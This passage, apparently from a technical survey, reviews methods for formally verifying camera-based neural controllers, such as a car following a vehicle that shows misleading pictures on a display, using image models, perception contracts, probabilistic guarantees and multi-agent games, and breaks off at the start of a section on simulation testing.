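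Splitting the initial states into small cells removes most of this error. For offsets between 0.7 and 0.8 metres, the estimate is between 0.4 and 1.1. The same crude method then puts the next offset between 0.15 and 0.6, close to the true range of 0.2 to 0.55.

### Image models from geometry

For simple scenes, engineers can derive the image model from the geometry of the camera. For example, the lead vehicle's display appears 60 pixels wide from 12 metres away. If the gap is between 11.5 and 12.5 metres, the width is between 57.6 and 62.7 pixels. Similar calculations for every edge in the scene give limits on the whole image.

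*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) applies this approach to aircraft landing. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) note that it derives constraints on the image from a continuous range of camera positions, but that its exactness limits it to one kind of change, a rotation combined with a shift.

Estornell and colleagues treat the image as a stack of cut-out shapes, each of which can move in its own way. In CartPole, a standard control task where a cart balances a pole, the cart slides and the pole turns. For each shape, their method bounds every pixel with linear formulas in the shape's position or angle, and then blends the layers. If a black pole covers between 20% and 60% of a pixel on a white background, the pixel's brightness is between 40% and 80%. The method passes these bounds through the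 controller to get a range of actions, and then through the dynamics to get a box of next states.

They tested this on three simulated tasks with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels, and obtained useful boxes for several steps ahead. Bounding the largest images took between 4 and 26 seconds per step, depending on the task. The boxes became looser with every step. For Acrobot, an arm with two joints, they were loosest with the largest images, but each image size had its own controller, so size may not be the cause. The results include the size of the reachable sets but not how many initial states are safe.

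The guarantee is sound for images made of such cut-outs, but Estornell and colleagues say that real scenes would need further guarantees. Their approach still suits an attacker who moves. It could model the lead vehicle as a shape that shifts and grows as the gap closes, a change that a pixel bound describes badly. The changing picture on the vehicle's display isn't a geometric transformation, so it would need separate treatment.

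### Aircraft taxiing with generated images

For scenes too complex for such formulas, researchers train a second network as the image model. In *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2022) used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images resembling its training data. Its inputs were an aeroplane's state and two numbers, called latents, that vary the image for a given state.

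In the set-up Akinwande and colleagues describe, an aeroplane taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A camera on the wing, simulated in the flight simulator X-Plane, produces images, which are reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. A small perception network estimates the aeroplane's offset and heading, and the controller steers in proportion to both. To make verification practical, Katz and colleagues trained a smaller network to imitate the GAN, divided the initial states into 16,384 cells and analysed the resulting system with standard verifiers.

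A proof of this kind covers every image the smaller network can produce when its latents stay within a chosen range. But the latents have no physical meaning, so nobody can tell whether that range includes, for example, a wet runway at dusk. The images also differ from the simulator's. On frames not used in training, their structural similarity score was 0.849, where 1 means identical.

### One image for each state

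Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, argue that such latents harm verification because engineers have to allow a wide range for them, which produces a much larger set of images than the camera would record. They therefore trained an image model without latents, which produces exactly one image for each state.

With the same verifier, this made the range of possible safety margins 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN, depending on the exercise. On average, the image model and controller still accounted for 67% to 78% of the remaining looseness in these bounds, and the dynamics accounted for the rest.

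In the braking exercise, a car starts 6 to 8 metres behind a stopped vehicle, travelling at 6 to 6.4 metres per second. Within two seconds, it must slow down without a collision and end up no more than 3.5 metres from that vehicle. Its braking strength can also vary. With 800 seconds of computing time, the method settled 44% of the initial set, counting proofs that the requirement holds and proofs that it fails. For CartPole, it settled 92%.

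The "real camera" images that Geng and colleagues compare their model with come from a simulator. In three of the four exercises, runs with the model stayed within 1% of runs with simulator images, measured against the range of each state variable. In the braking exercise, the difference was 4.45%, only slightly smaller than the GAN's 5.26%.

A single image per state cannot contain the attack set, or even the ordinary effects of weather. The training method gives the most weight to pixels that change the controller's action when covered, and penalises images that lead to a different action. This is sensible for ordinary driving, but an attacker looks for images that produce unusual reactions, possibly by changing parts that the controller otherwise ignores.

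### Latents with a physical meaning

Akinwande and colleagues keep the latents but tie them to measurable conditions such as lighting. The state determines the shapes in the image, while the latents adjust the image's appearance. A proof over a range of latents then applies to a stated range of conditions, to the extent that the model is accurate.

Their main test is emergency braking in the driving simulator CARLA. A car approaches a stationary obstacle from up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second. The network estimates the distance from an image of 32 by 32 pixels, and the controller sets the brakes 20 times a second. Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) had introduced this benchmark with GANs as image models and divided the initial states into 10,000 cells. Akinwande and colleagues compare their results with those of Cai and colleagues:

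| Image model | Verifier | Cells proved safe | Cells with an unsafe run | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey images | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, grey images | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Physical latents, colour images | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

A rough calculation from the car's braking constants shows that perception can decide the result in only about 2,900 cells. In about 3,770 others, the car stops before the obstacle even without braking, because it still slows by 2.53 metres per second squared. About 3,310 more contain initial states from which even full braking, at 7.93 metres per second squared, cannot stop it in time. Of the 2,900 cells, Akinwande and colleagues proved the grey-image system safe in roughly 2,760 and found unsafe runs in about 150.

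They proved 3,774 cells safe by backward analysis, which starts from the unsafe states and works out where the car could have come from. That is close to the number of cells in which the car stops without braking, and the proved cells include all 2,669 that Cai and colleagues had proved. The earlier method therefore seems to have proved safety only where the camera did not matter. In those cells the car would avoid the obstacle whatever an attacker showed the camera, but the proof does not show how good the car's perception is.

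The complete result for grey images depends on the less accurate image model, a GAN that scored 0.449 for structural similarity, compared with 0.823 for the new model of colour images. With the newer model, 1,825 cells remained unresolved, and the researchers had not yet analysed 1,822 of them. They also replaced the benchmark's original perception network with one that is easier to verify but less accurate, with an average distance error of 0.384 metres instead of 0.166.

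Neither image model is formally guaranteed to match a real camera, as Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge. Similarity scores are averages over test frames, so they don't limit the largest difference between modelled and real images. To satisfy the inclusion condition, engineers would need such a limit and would have to add it as a margin to the verified set.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a bound on the perception error, stated as a function of the true state. Engineers can prove that the controller is safe whenever the contract holds, without modelling images, and check separately that the network satisfies the contract. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes several methods for deriving such bounds.

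In the lane example, the next offset is at most 1 metre if

$$e(x) \le 2 - |x|.$$

The network is allowed to be off by up to 2 metres when the car is in the centre, but only 1 metre when it is at the edge. If engineers replace the network, they must check the new one against this bound but need not repeat the proof about the controller.

If an attacker raises the error to 1.2 metres, the bound on the offset rises from 0.8 metres to 1.0 and then 1.1 metres, so the proof fails. The car moves to exactly these positions if the attacker makes each estimate 1.2 metres too far to the left, so the failure is not caused by loose bounds.

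However, the attacker needs three successive errors of 1.2 metres to push the car out of its lane from an offset of 0.3 metres. If the attacker succeeds only in every other frame and the error is at most 0.3 metres in between, the offset settles into a pattern that never exceeds about 0.9 metres. A defence that stops every second attack would therefore keep this car in its lane, although it would score poorly in a test of single frames.

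Engineers often estimate the error bound from sample images, which can support a contract for ordinary traffic. Against an attacker, the contract needs a certificate that covers the whole attack set and is adapted to a numerical estimate. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that the proof also gives no indication of how dangerous the system is if the contract fails.

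### Contracts for a group of drones

Watson and colleagues list *Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control* (Hsieh, Koh and colleagues, 2024) among the contract-based approaches. In a swarm, each member's error can affect the others. For example, ten drones might follow a leader in a line, each trying to stay 5 metres behind the one in front and judging the gap by camera with an error of at most 0.3 metres. Once they have settled, every gap is at least 4.7 metres, so the contract rules out collisions between neighbours. But the errors can add up along the line, leaving the last drone as much as 3 metres from its intended place.

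This reasoning assumes that every pair satisfies the contract. If one drone shows its follower a misleading pattern, that follower can drift much further, and the drones behind it will move with it even if their own perception is accurate. A contract based on natural errors doesn't cover a drone that misleads its follower.

### Probabilities for bright and dark conditions

When no useful error bound holds in every frame, engineers can estimate how often the network is wrong and calculate the probability of an accident. Watson and colleagues did this for TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental taxiing network. They divided the aeroplane's position into five ranges and its heading into three, then used labelled images to count how often the network reported each combination of ranges for each true combination. These counts give the probabilities in a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends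 only on the current one. Software can then calculate the probability that the aeroplane strays more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees from it.

They did this separately for bright and dark images, because the network's heading accuracy was 91.25% in bright images and 53.87% in dark ones. In dark images, when the aeroplane was centred and pointing straight ahead, the network classified its state correctly 499 times but as a heading error to one side 621 times.

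The figures below are worst-case failure probabilities for an aeroplane that has at least a 90% chance of starting centred and straight. Each period lasts 20 steps.

| First period | Second period | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Mixed data | Mixed data | 30.7% |

An engineer with only the mixed data would not have discovered that the system works fairly well in good light and badly in the dark.

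Watson and colleagues also give a rule for conditions that change in an unknown order. If the probability of failure in any one period is at most $\varepsilon$, and each period ends in a situation where the same limit applies again, the probability of failure over $k$ periods is at most

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

The researchers proved this for bright and dark periods in any order, with $\varepsilon = 0.306$ and a restricted set of starting conditions. The upper limit on the probability of failure is 51.8% for two periods and 83.9% for five. These limits are too high to give much assurance, and the researchers advise caution about them because the model simplifies the real system. The method was more informative in a second study, of a model racing car with a laser scanner. The worst-case probability of failure was 33.8% for four left turns and 6.9% for four right turns, so the designers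 can see where to improve the car.

The model draws a new perception error at every step, based only on the current state and lighting. If the network fails in 10% of frames, three failures in a row have a probability of 0.1% under this model. But a shadow or a smear on the lens can spoil many frames together, so the true probability could be close to 10%. An attacker can deliberately cause the same kind of repeated failure by keeping a harmful picture on the display.

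### Uncertain error rates and new environments

Error rates estimated from a limited number of images are uncertain, so Peper and colleagues replace each probability with a confidence interval. If a network gives a wrong estimate in 10 of 100 images, a 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 4.9% to 17.6%. Their verifier assumes the worst combination of rates within the intervals. The resulting guarantee combines a confidence level with a minimum probability of safety, for example 95% confidence that at least 90% of runs are safe.

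The guarantee applies to the environment where the images came from. Before using the system elsewhere, engineers collect new data and calculate how likely the new error rates are to lie within the old intervals. If this probability is 80%, they can have 80% confidence in the original safety figure.

The calculation gives a separate confidence for each state, and engineers have to combine these into one number. The lowest confidence is the cautious choice, but it can be very low simply because some states have little data, so Peper and colleagues recommend the median. The median may be a reasonable summary for ordinary use, but it can be high even if confidence is poor in almost half the states. An attacker who can steer the system into particular states would choose ones where confidence is poor.

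### What would change with an attacker

None of these studies models an attacking agent. They allow for the following kinds of variation:

| Approach | What can vary | What the analysis covers |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric transformations | Positions and angles of objects | Every value in the reachable set |
| GAN for taxiing | Latents without physical meaning | Every value in a chosen range |
| One image per state | Initial state and, in one exercise, brake strength | Every value in the initial set |
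| Physical latents | Lighting and weather | Every value, chosen anew at each step |
| Bright and dark scenarios | Lighting and random perception errors | Any order of lighting, average error rates |
| Confidence intervals | Rates of perception errors | The worst rates within the intervals |

The model with physical latents comes closest to what the following car needs. Its proofs would hold even if an opponent controlled the weather and changed it 20 times a second in response to the car. If engineers added the picture on the lead vehicle's display to the latents, the proofs would also cover an adaptive attacker.

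The braking benchmark's low resolution would make this easier to try. From 12 metres away, in an image 32 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, the display would be 3 pixels wide and have 27 colour values. At 3 metres, it would be 12 pixels wide and have 432. The bounds might still quickly become too loose to prove anything. Success at this resolution would also be weak evidence about a car whose camera shows the display in detail.

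Including the attacker's movements would require more computation. The braking benchmark has two state variables, each divided into 100 ranges. Adding two more, for the lead vehicle's speed and its position in the lane, divided the same way, would raise the number of cells from 10,000 to 100 million. If each cell took the same average GPU time as in the grey-image proof, the total would be about 10 million GPU-hours, although larger cells in easy regions would reduce it. Engineers would also have to limit how sharply the lead vehicle can brake or swerve, because otherwise the verifier would find collisions that no perception network could prevent.

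## Verification when the attacker is a player with its own strategy

In a closed-loop proof, engineers can model an attacking agent as a disturbance that may take any value, but they fix the victim's behaviour in advance. If the victim can choose between several actions, engineers also need to know whether at least one of them keeps it safe, and what each agent knows when it chooses.

### Agents with a perception network and a decision rule

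In 2020, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, introduced the neural interpreted systems that Kouvaros later reviewed. Each agent has a private state, such as its speed, and a percept, which is the latest output of its perception network. A conventional decision rule lists the actions that the agent may take for each combination of the two. The system then runs in rounds:

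1. Every agent picks one of its permitted actions.
2. All agents act at once, which changes their private states and the shared environment.
3. Each agent's network takes in the new state of the environment and produces a new percept.

Every part of the model must be piecewise linear, meaning it consists of finitely many linear pieces. ReLU networks have this property, and engineers can approximate curved motion with straight segments.

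### What an agent can bring about

The formula $\langle\langle own \rangle\rangle X^k\, safe$ means that "own", the aircraft whose safety is in question, can bring about safety at step $k$. The intruder, "int", is a second aircraft nearby. The formula belongs to a bounded version of alternating-time temporal logic, which describes what groups of agents can achieve within a fixed number of steps. When $k = 2$, it means that own has a first action such that, whatever the intruder does, own then has a second action that leads to safety, whatever the intruder does next.

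The formula covers only the state at step $k$. Two aircraft that nearly collide at step 2 and are well apart at step 3 satisfy it for $k = 3$. To cover the first two steps, engineers can nest the formula as $\langle\langle own \rangle\rangle X\,(safe \wedge \langle\langle own \rangle\rangle X\, safe)$.

The dual form, $int\,X^k\, safe$, reads "irrespective of the intruder's actions, the system is safe at step $k$". The formal definition is weaker than this wording suggests, because it requires only that own has a safe reply to each thing the intruder might do. Suppose two aircraft are on a collision course and each can climb or descend. They are safe if they do different things and collide otherwise. Own has a safe reply to each choice by the intruder, so the dual form holds. But own has no single choice that is safe against both, so $\langle\langle own \rangle\rangle X\, safe$ fails. A pilot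 who has to act without knowing the intruder's choice needs that formula to hold.

### Unrolling the choices into one program

To prove $\langle\langle own \rangle\rangle X^k\, safe$, the verifier searches for an initial state in which every choice by own has a bad outcome. It writes this search as a mixed-integer linear program, using the same big-M encoding as for single networks.

With one step and two possible accelerations for each aircraft, the program contains the initial state and two copies of the next state, one for each acceleration own could choose. In each copy, binary variables select the intruder's acceleration, and a constraint requires the next state to be unsafe. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, own cannot guarantee safety from that initial state. If no such values exist, the formula holds for every initial state in the set.

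Each further step needs twice as many new copies as the one before, so $k$ steps need $2^{k+1} - 2$ copies of later states in total, or 2 for one step and 62 for five. Akintunde and colleagues also tried splitting every either-or choice into a separate, smaller program. Computers can solve these programs in parallel, and a solution to any one of them is a counterexample. Proving the formula requires showing that none has a solution.

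Both methods are sound and complete in theory, but the solver works with rounded numbers and accepts constraint violations of up to $10^{-6}$, so the warning from Szász and colleagues about rounding applies here too.

Akintunde and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. They also show that it is in coNEXPTIME, so when a formula fails, a computer can check a suitable counterexample in at most exponential time. This upper bound comes from the size of the program, which can grow exponentially with the number of steps. It is an open question whether polynomial memory is always enough.

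The problem is undecidable if the number of steps is unlimited, as Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021) proved in *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*. Piecewise-linear steps repeated without limit can simulate any computer program, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will stop.

### Two aircraft on a collision course

The case study in the 2020 paper uses VerticalCAS, a prototype that advises pilots whether to climb or descend. It has nine neural networks, and the previous advisory determines which one runs next. Each network takes four numbers: the difference in altitude between two aircraft, their two climb rates and the time until they lose horizontal separation. Each has seven hidden layers of 45 units and scores nine possible advisories. In earlier studies the intruder flew level, but here both aircraft carry the system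 and can climb or descend.

In the test, "safe" means more than 100 feet of vertical separation. The aircraft start 25 seconds before they lose horizontal separation, with own descending and the intruder climbing. The initial altitude difference varies by only 2 feet either way around one of four values, and everything else is fixed. With the search written as a single program, checking $\langle\langle own \rangle\rangle X^k\, safe$ took the following times, in seconds:

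| Intruder's initial height above own | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30 feet | 0.53 | 303 | over an hour | over an hour |
| 10 feet | 4.17 | 994 | over an hour | over an hour |
| 50 feet | 0.16 | 0.67 | 3.20 | 9.63 |
| 90 feet | 0.16 | 0.85 | 3.40 | 9.22 |

The three-step check from −30 feet ran faster, in 59 seconds, when the search was split into smaller programs, but no four-step check finished within an hour that way. If every copy of a later state needs one network per aircraft, a five-step program contains 124 networks with about 39,000 ReLU units in total, so the wide range of times is not surprising.

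The one-step checks took under a second, but they give no information about the networks. The pilots' first accelerations depend on the advisories in force at the start, so a new advisory can affect the flight only from the second step on. If the aircraft start 50 feet apart, they can be at most about 74 feet apart after one second, even if both pilots separate at the largest acceleration the model allows. The formula must therefore fail in a one-step check from that distance, whatever the networks advise.

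The longest checks cover five seconds of flight and end about 20 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. They also limit the intruder to accelerations that fit its own advisories, which a hostile pilot would ignore. Engineers could let the intruder use all eleven accelerations in the model, but each copy of a later state would then need eleven alternative sets of constraints instead of two.

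### What the strategies leave out

Strategies in neural interpreted systems are memoryless and non-uniform. A memoryless strategy depends only on the agent's current private state and percept, so the agent can use earlier percepts only if the designer stores them in that state. A non-uniform strategy lets an agent act differently in two situations that look the same to it.

This matters for the vehicle that blocks the road behind a picture of the same road empty, because the following car gets the percept "clear" whether the road is blocked or empty. Suppose the car's rule permits both braking and driving on, and "safe" excludes both a collision and an emergency stop on an empty road. The car can then stay safe by braking if the road is blocked and driving on if it is empty. The verifier would report that the formula holds in both states, although a car that relies on its current percept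 can't distinguish them to choose the right action.

Engineers can close this gap by giving the victim a rule that sets exactly one action for each combination of private state and percept. Checking the formula tests that rule against everything the attacker can do. Allowing the attacker non-uniform strategies is harmless, because they only give it more information than it may have in practice. Memory would not help the attacker, since the check already covers every sequence of its actions.

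The victim, however, could benefit from memory. If a car detected a vehicle ahead a second ago, an image of an empty road is suspect. ATL*AS (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a tool for strategies that can use the whole history and applies it to a cybersecurity scenario with an attacker and several defenders. The tool checks the full logic without a step limit, but only for systems with finitely many states and no perception networks. Its worst-case computing time is doubly exponential.

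### A guard who has to choose where to look

None of these strategies uses randomness, which can help when an opponent tries to predict the victim's actions. The aircraft that had no safe choice between climbing and descending could toss a coin and be safe half the time, whatever the intruder did.

Suppose a guard robot can watch the north or the south entrance of a building, while an intruder picks one of them at the same moment. The robot's perception network detects the intruder with probability 0.9 in the north and 0.6 in the south, and never at the entrance it isn't watching. The attack succeeds with these probabilities:

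| | Intruder goes north | Intruder goes south |
|---|---|---|
| Guard watches north | 0.1 | 1 |
| Guard watches south | 1 | 0.4 |

If the guard always watched north, where its network is better, the intruder would go south and always succeed. Let $p$ be the probability that the guard watches north. Its best choice makes detection equally likely at both entrances:

$$0.9\,p = 0.6\,(1-p), \qquad p = 0.4.$$

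The guard detects the intruder with probability 0.36, and the attack succeeds with probability 0.64. At equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, the intruder also goes north 40% of the time. The guard watches the south more often because its network is weaker there.

Raising the southern detection rate to 0.9 lets the guard split its time equally and lowers the attacker's chance of success to 0.55. Perfect detection in the north, with the south still at 0.6, would lower it only to 0.625. Engineers can therefore use the game to decide which part of the perception system to improve first.

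The calculated success probability of 0.64 depends on detection rates that hold against this intruder, so rates measured on ordinary visitors don't guarantee it. Suppose the intruder wears a pattern that cuts the northern detection rate to 0.3. If the guard doesn't know this and still watches north 40% of the time, the intruder goes north and succeeds with probability 0.88. A guard that knew would watch north two thirds of the time and limit that probability to 0.80.

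### Games over regions with the same percept

*Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2024) extends this kind of reasoning to agents that move through a continuous environment. Two agents choose actions simultaneously, and chance can influence what follows. Each agent's network maps the state of the environment to one of finitely many percepts. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one agent gains, the other loses.

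Value iteration computes what the game is worth to the first agent from each state. It starts with a rough guess $V_0$ and improves it repeatedly:

$$V_{t+1}(s) = \max_{u_1} \min_{u_2}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s,a_1,a_2) + \beta\, V_t(s') \,\big].$$

Here $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the probabilities with which the agents choose their actions $a_1$ and $a_2$, $r$ is the immediate reward, and $s'$ is the next state. The discount factor $\beta$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each round multiplies the error of the guess by at most $\beta$.

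Each round solves a small game like the guard's for every state, using the values of the states that can follow it. If the intruder had to pass two identical checkpoints, reaching the second would be worth 0.64 to it. The first checkpoint would be the same game with a prize of 0.64 instead of 1, so without discounting, the whole attack would succeed with probability $0.64 \times 0.64$, or about 0.41.

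A continuous environment has infinitely many states, so the algorithm groups them into regions, starting with states that produce the same percept. For a ReLU classifier, these regions have flat boundaries. The algorithm then splits them further, because states with the same percept can lead to states with different percepts. For example, suppose the network maps all positions between 1 and 2 to one cell, and the vehicle moves right by 0.5. A vehicle in the left half stays in the cell, while one in the right half enters the next, so the two halves need separate values. The number of regions stays finite in every round, but it can grow quickly.

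In the case study, a red vehicle tries to park on a square with two parking spots, and a blue vehicle tries to block or hit it. The perception function takes a vehicle's two coordinates and returns which of 16 grid cells contains it. Yan and colleagues define a version that uses a network with ten hidden units, but they ran their prototype with a simpler function that rounds the coordinates up.

The scoring would be unsuitable for verifying a network under attack. The penalty for a crash is 1,000 points, but it applies only when the perceived positions of both vehicles fall in the same cell. If a pattern made the network output the wrong cell, a real crash could go unrecorded. The discount factor of 0.6 also reduces the penalty for a crash five steps ahead to about 78 points. To certify safety, engineers would need to score true positions and use a discount factor much closer to 1, which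 slows value iteration.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation of the model. Although the agents have perception networks, their strategies can depend on the full state of the game, including exact positions. The percepts affect which actions are available and how the agents' internal states change, but a strategy can still depend on the true state when a percept is wrong, so a victim in this model knows more than a real one would.

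*Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) defines the same kind of game for any number of agents. *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) computes equilibria over a limited number of steps for agents whose goals differ but are not directly opposed. It shows that working backwards from the last step can produce arbitrarily bad equilibria, and proposes an approximate method that improves a solution repeatedly. The lead vehicle in the display attack is an agent of this kind, since its goal is to redirect the following car without a crash. But an equilibrium protects the victim only if the engineers are right about the attacker's goals, whereas a zero-sum guarantee holds whatever the attacker wants, provided that the reward measures the victim's safety.

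### A victim that sees only percepts

In *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023) give the two agents different information. The victim knows its own internal state, actions and percepts. The opponent knows everything, including exact positions and the latest output of the victim's network.

The victim has to act on a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the environment. Suppose it gives probability 0.5 to the vehicle ahead being 10 metres away, 0.3 to 15 metres and 0.2 to 20 metres. If its network reports "far" at 15 and 20 metres but not at 10, a report of "far" rules out 10 metres and raises the other two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. Before each correction, the victim also has to allow for how the opponent is likely to have moved.

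If neither agent knew the full state, each would have to consider what the other believed, what the other believed about those beliefs, and so on without end. An opponent that knows everything can reconstruct the victim's belief, which avoids this regress and makes the game much easier to solve.

The algorithm, called NS-HSVI, keeps a lower and an upper bound on the reward the victim can expect:

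1. Begin at the initial belief, with rough first bounds set as in an earlier method for games with finitely many states.
2. Solve the one-step game at the current belief twice, with the lower and then the upper bounds as the value of what follows. Use the results to tighten both bounds.
3. Move to the next belief where the bounds are furthest apart, after allowing for how likely the game is to reach it and how far ahead it lies. Repeat the second step there.
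4. When no following belief has too large a gap, go back along the path and update each belief again.
5. Start again from the initial belief until its bounds differ by at most a chosen $\varepsilon$.

In this algorithm, $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance on the expected reward, not a limit on pixel changes. Suppose every step in a crash gave a reward of −1, every other step gave 0, and $\beta$ were 0.9. The expected reward could then be anything from −10 to 0. The algorithm might end with bounds of −0.32 and −0.30 on the true value. If the victim played optimally, no opponent could push its expected reward below −0.32.

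The lower bound uses functions that are constant on each of finitely many regions. The upper bound uses stored beliefs whose value the algorithm has already bounded from above, and it relies on the fact that uncertainty cannot help the victim. For example, if two beliefs are worth at most −1 and −3, an equal mixture of them is worth at most −2. Yan and colleagues prove that the algorithm always terminates with the requested gap between the bounds. The proof covers only games that have a well-defined value, and some games of this kind with infinitely many states may not have one.

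### Why the opponent should know everything

An attacker that knows less has fewer strategies, because it can't base its actions on facts it doesn't observe. Any result the victim can guarantee against a fully informed attacker therefore also holds against a less informed one, though the guarantee may be more pessimistic than necessary. The lead vehicle could see the victim's position through its rear camera but not the network's outputs, so a model that assumes a fully informed attacker would overestimate what the lead vehicle knew.

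Both agents act at the same moment, so the attacker may know that the guard watches north 40% of the time, but not where it will look next. An attacker that could see which way the guard turned before choosing its own move would succeed every time.

Even an opponent that knows everything can choose only from a finite list of actions, and the environment's state determines the victim's percept in a fixed way. If neither the actions nor the state includes the picture on the display, the opponent cannot use the display to fool the network.

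The initial belief also weakens the guarantee. Yan and colleagues represent each belief as a finite set of weighted possible states, called particles. Their bounds apply to the average over these particles, with the actual starting state drawn at random. But an attacker could choose a starting position between the particles, or one where the victim does worst. Engineers would have to check such positions separately.

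### A pedestrian and an evader

In the first case study of the partially observable game, a car approaches a pedestrian at a crossing. The car's network takes four numbers, the coordinates of the pedestrian's bounding box in two successive frames, and classifies the pedestrian as unlikely, likely or very likely to cross. Yan and colleagues trained it on data from real traffic videos. The pedestrian can step out or go back at any time, and the car chooses how to accelerate or brake.

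The algorithm often found safe strategies for the car. In the simulations shown in the paper, the pedestrian always crosses from right to left. In one, the network recognises the pedestrian's intention early, and the car avoids the crash. From another starting point, it recognises the intention much later, and the researchers could not find a strategy that was always safe. The analysis takes the bounding box as given, so it doesn't cover an attack that moves the box or makes it disappear.

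In the second case study, a pursuer tries to catch an evader. The pursuer's network takes the pursuer's two coordinates in the plane and reports one of nine grid cells. Yan and colleagues trained an accurate network and a coarser one. The coarser network repeatedly reported the wrong cell, and the pursuer then moved in the wrong direction. The evader knew both the true position and the reported cell and exploited these errors, so the pursuer did considerably worse than with the accurate network. As in the games of Gleave and colleagues, the opponent exploits a perception failure through movement alone, but here the algorithm calculates the exploiting strategy instead of learning it through training.

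### Any number of agents, and agents with memory

Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell (2024), in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, address systems with an unknown number of agents, such as drone swarms, which checking one size at a time could never fully cover. They build every agent from one template, with a perception network and a programmed rule, and reduce the problem to checking neural interpreted systems with a limited number of agents. They test the method on a social dilemma about guarding. Their logic can express what happens on some or all possible runs within a limited number of steps, but not what particular agents can force. A single hostile drone with different abilities does not fit directly, because all agents share one template. Engineers could add hostile actions to the template, but then every drone could use them.

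In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) verify agents whose networks carry information from one step to the next. This memory can protect the following car, but it can also preserve the effects of an attack. Suppose the car follows at a constant distance and estimates that distance by adding 80% of its previous estimate to 20% of the new measurement. One false measurement shifts the estimate by 20% of the error. Ten in a row with the same error shift it by 89% of that error, and after the attack stops, the car needs about three more measurements to remove half of the shift.

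The same example shows how a proof can cover unlimited time. If the estimate starts within 1 metre of the truth and every measurement is also within 1 metre, the next estimate is off by at most $0.8 + 0.2 = 1$ metre. The same reasoning applies at every later step. An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains the starting states and that the system can never leave. Hosseini and colleagues search for such sets automatically. The search may fail, because verification over unlimited time is undecidable, but if it finds an invariant whose states are all safe, this proves that the system stays safe forever.

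On CartPole, they proved that one controller with two recurrent layers keeps the pole balanced indefinitely, for four different limits on its angle. Each proof took less than 12 seconds. The proofs apply to a piecewise-linear approximation of the cart's motion. For a simulated lunar lander in wind, ten-step checks took 396 to 553 seconds, while the best earlier method took 3.5 to 4 times as long. The abstract's claim of a tenfold improvement over that method holds only for some checks of up to three steps.

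All agents in these experiments follow fixed, trained networks, so none of them chooses a strategy against another. But the proofs cover everything the environment might do. Engineers could therefore include an attacker's possible actions in the environment and obtain a guarantee for a victim with memory that holds however the attacker reacts.

### A few numbers instead of an image

The perception functions in these case studies take very small inputs:

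| Case study | Numbers in one observation | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft | 4 | Accelerations of both pilots |
| Parking | 2 per vehicle | Actions of both vehicles |
| Pedestrian and car | 4 | Actions of both |
| Pursuer and evader | 2 | Actions of both |
| CartPole | 2 | Fixed start, with the cart centred and the pole upright |
| Pendulum | 2 | Starting position |
| Lunar lander | 5 | Starting state and wind |
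| Two or four agents covering landmarks | 8 or 16 | Starting positions |

A colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels has 921,600 values, but the network in each of these studies receives only positions, angles or speeds that are already correct. An opponent can therefore influence the network's input only by moving, so we can learn little from these studies about an opposing vehicle with a display.

The number of inputs matters because the game algorithms divide the whole input space into regions. A network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units can divide a two-dimensional input space into at most 5,051 pieces on which it is linear. With four inputs, the limit is about 4.1 million, and with 100 or more it is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Many pieces may share a percept, but an exact method still has to find the boundaries.

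Engineers could avoid modelling the camera in the game by calculating separately, for each region of positions, which percepts the attacker can cause. The game would let the attacker choose any percept from that list. If the display could make the following car's network report "near" or "far" at 12 metres but never "clear", the attacker would have two options there, whatever pictures it used. The victim's guarantee would hold against the display as long as each list included every percept the attacker could cause. Engineers would still need a certificate covering every image in the attack set at that distance to show that "clear" is impossible, but the game would need only positions, speeds and a few percepts.

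## Searching for failures in simulation

Closed-loop proofs need a mathematical model of the camera and so far handle only small images. A simulator avoids both limits because it only has to run the system. Engineers can connect the complete driving software to a rendered road, let a simulated attacker act, and record what happens. Such runs never amount to a proof, but engineers can replay and study every failure they find.

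### The test loop

Simulation-based testing repeats five steps:

1. A scenario description sets out what may vary, such as the gap between two vehicles, the height of the sun and the picture on a display.
2. A simulator renders the camera image for the current moment.
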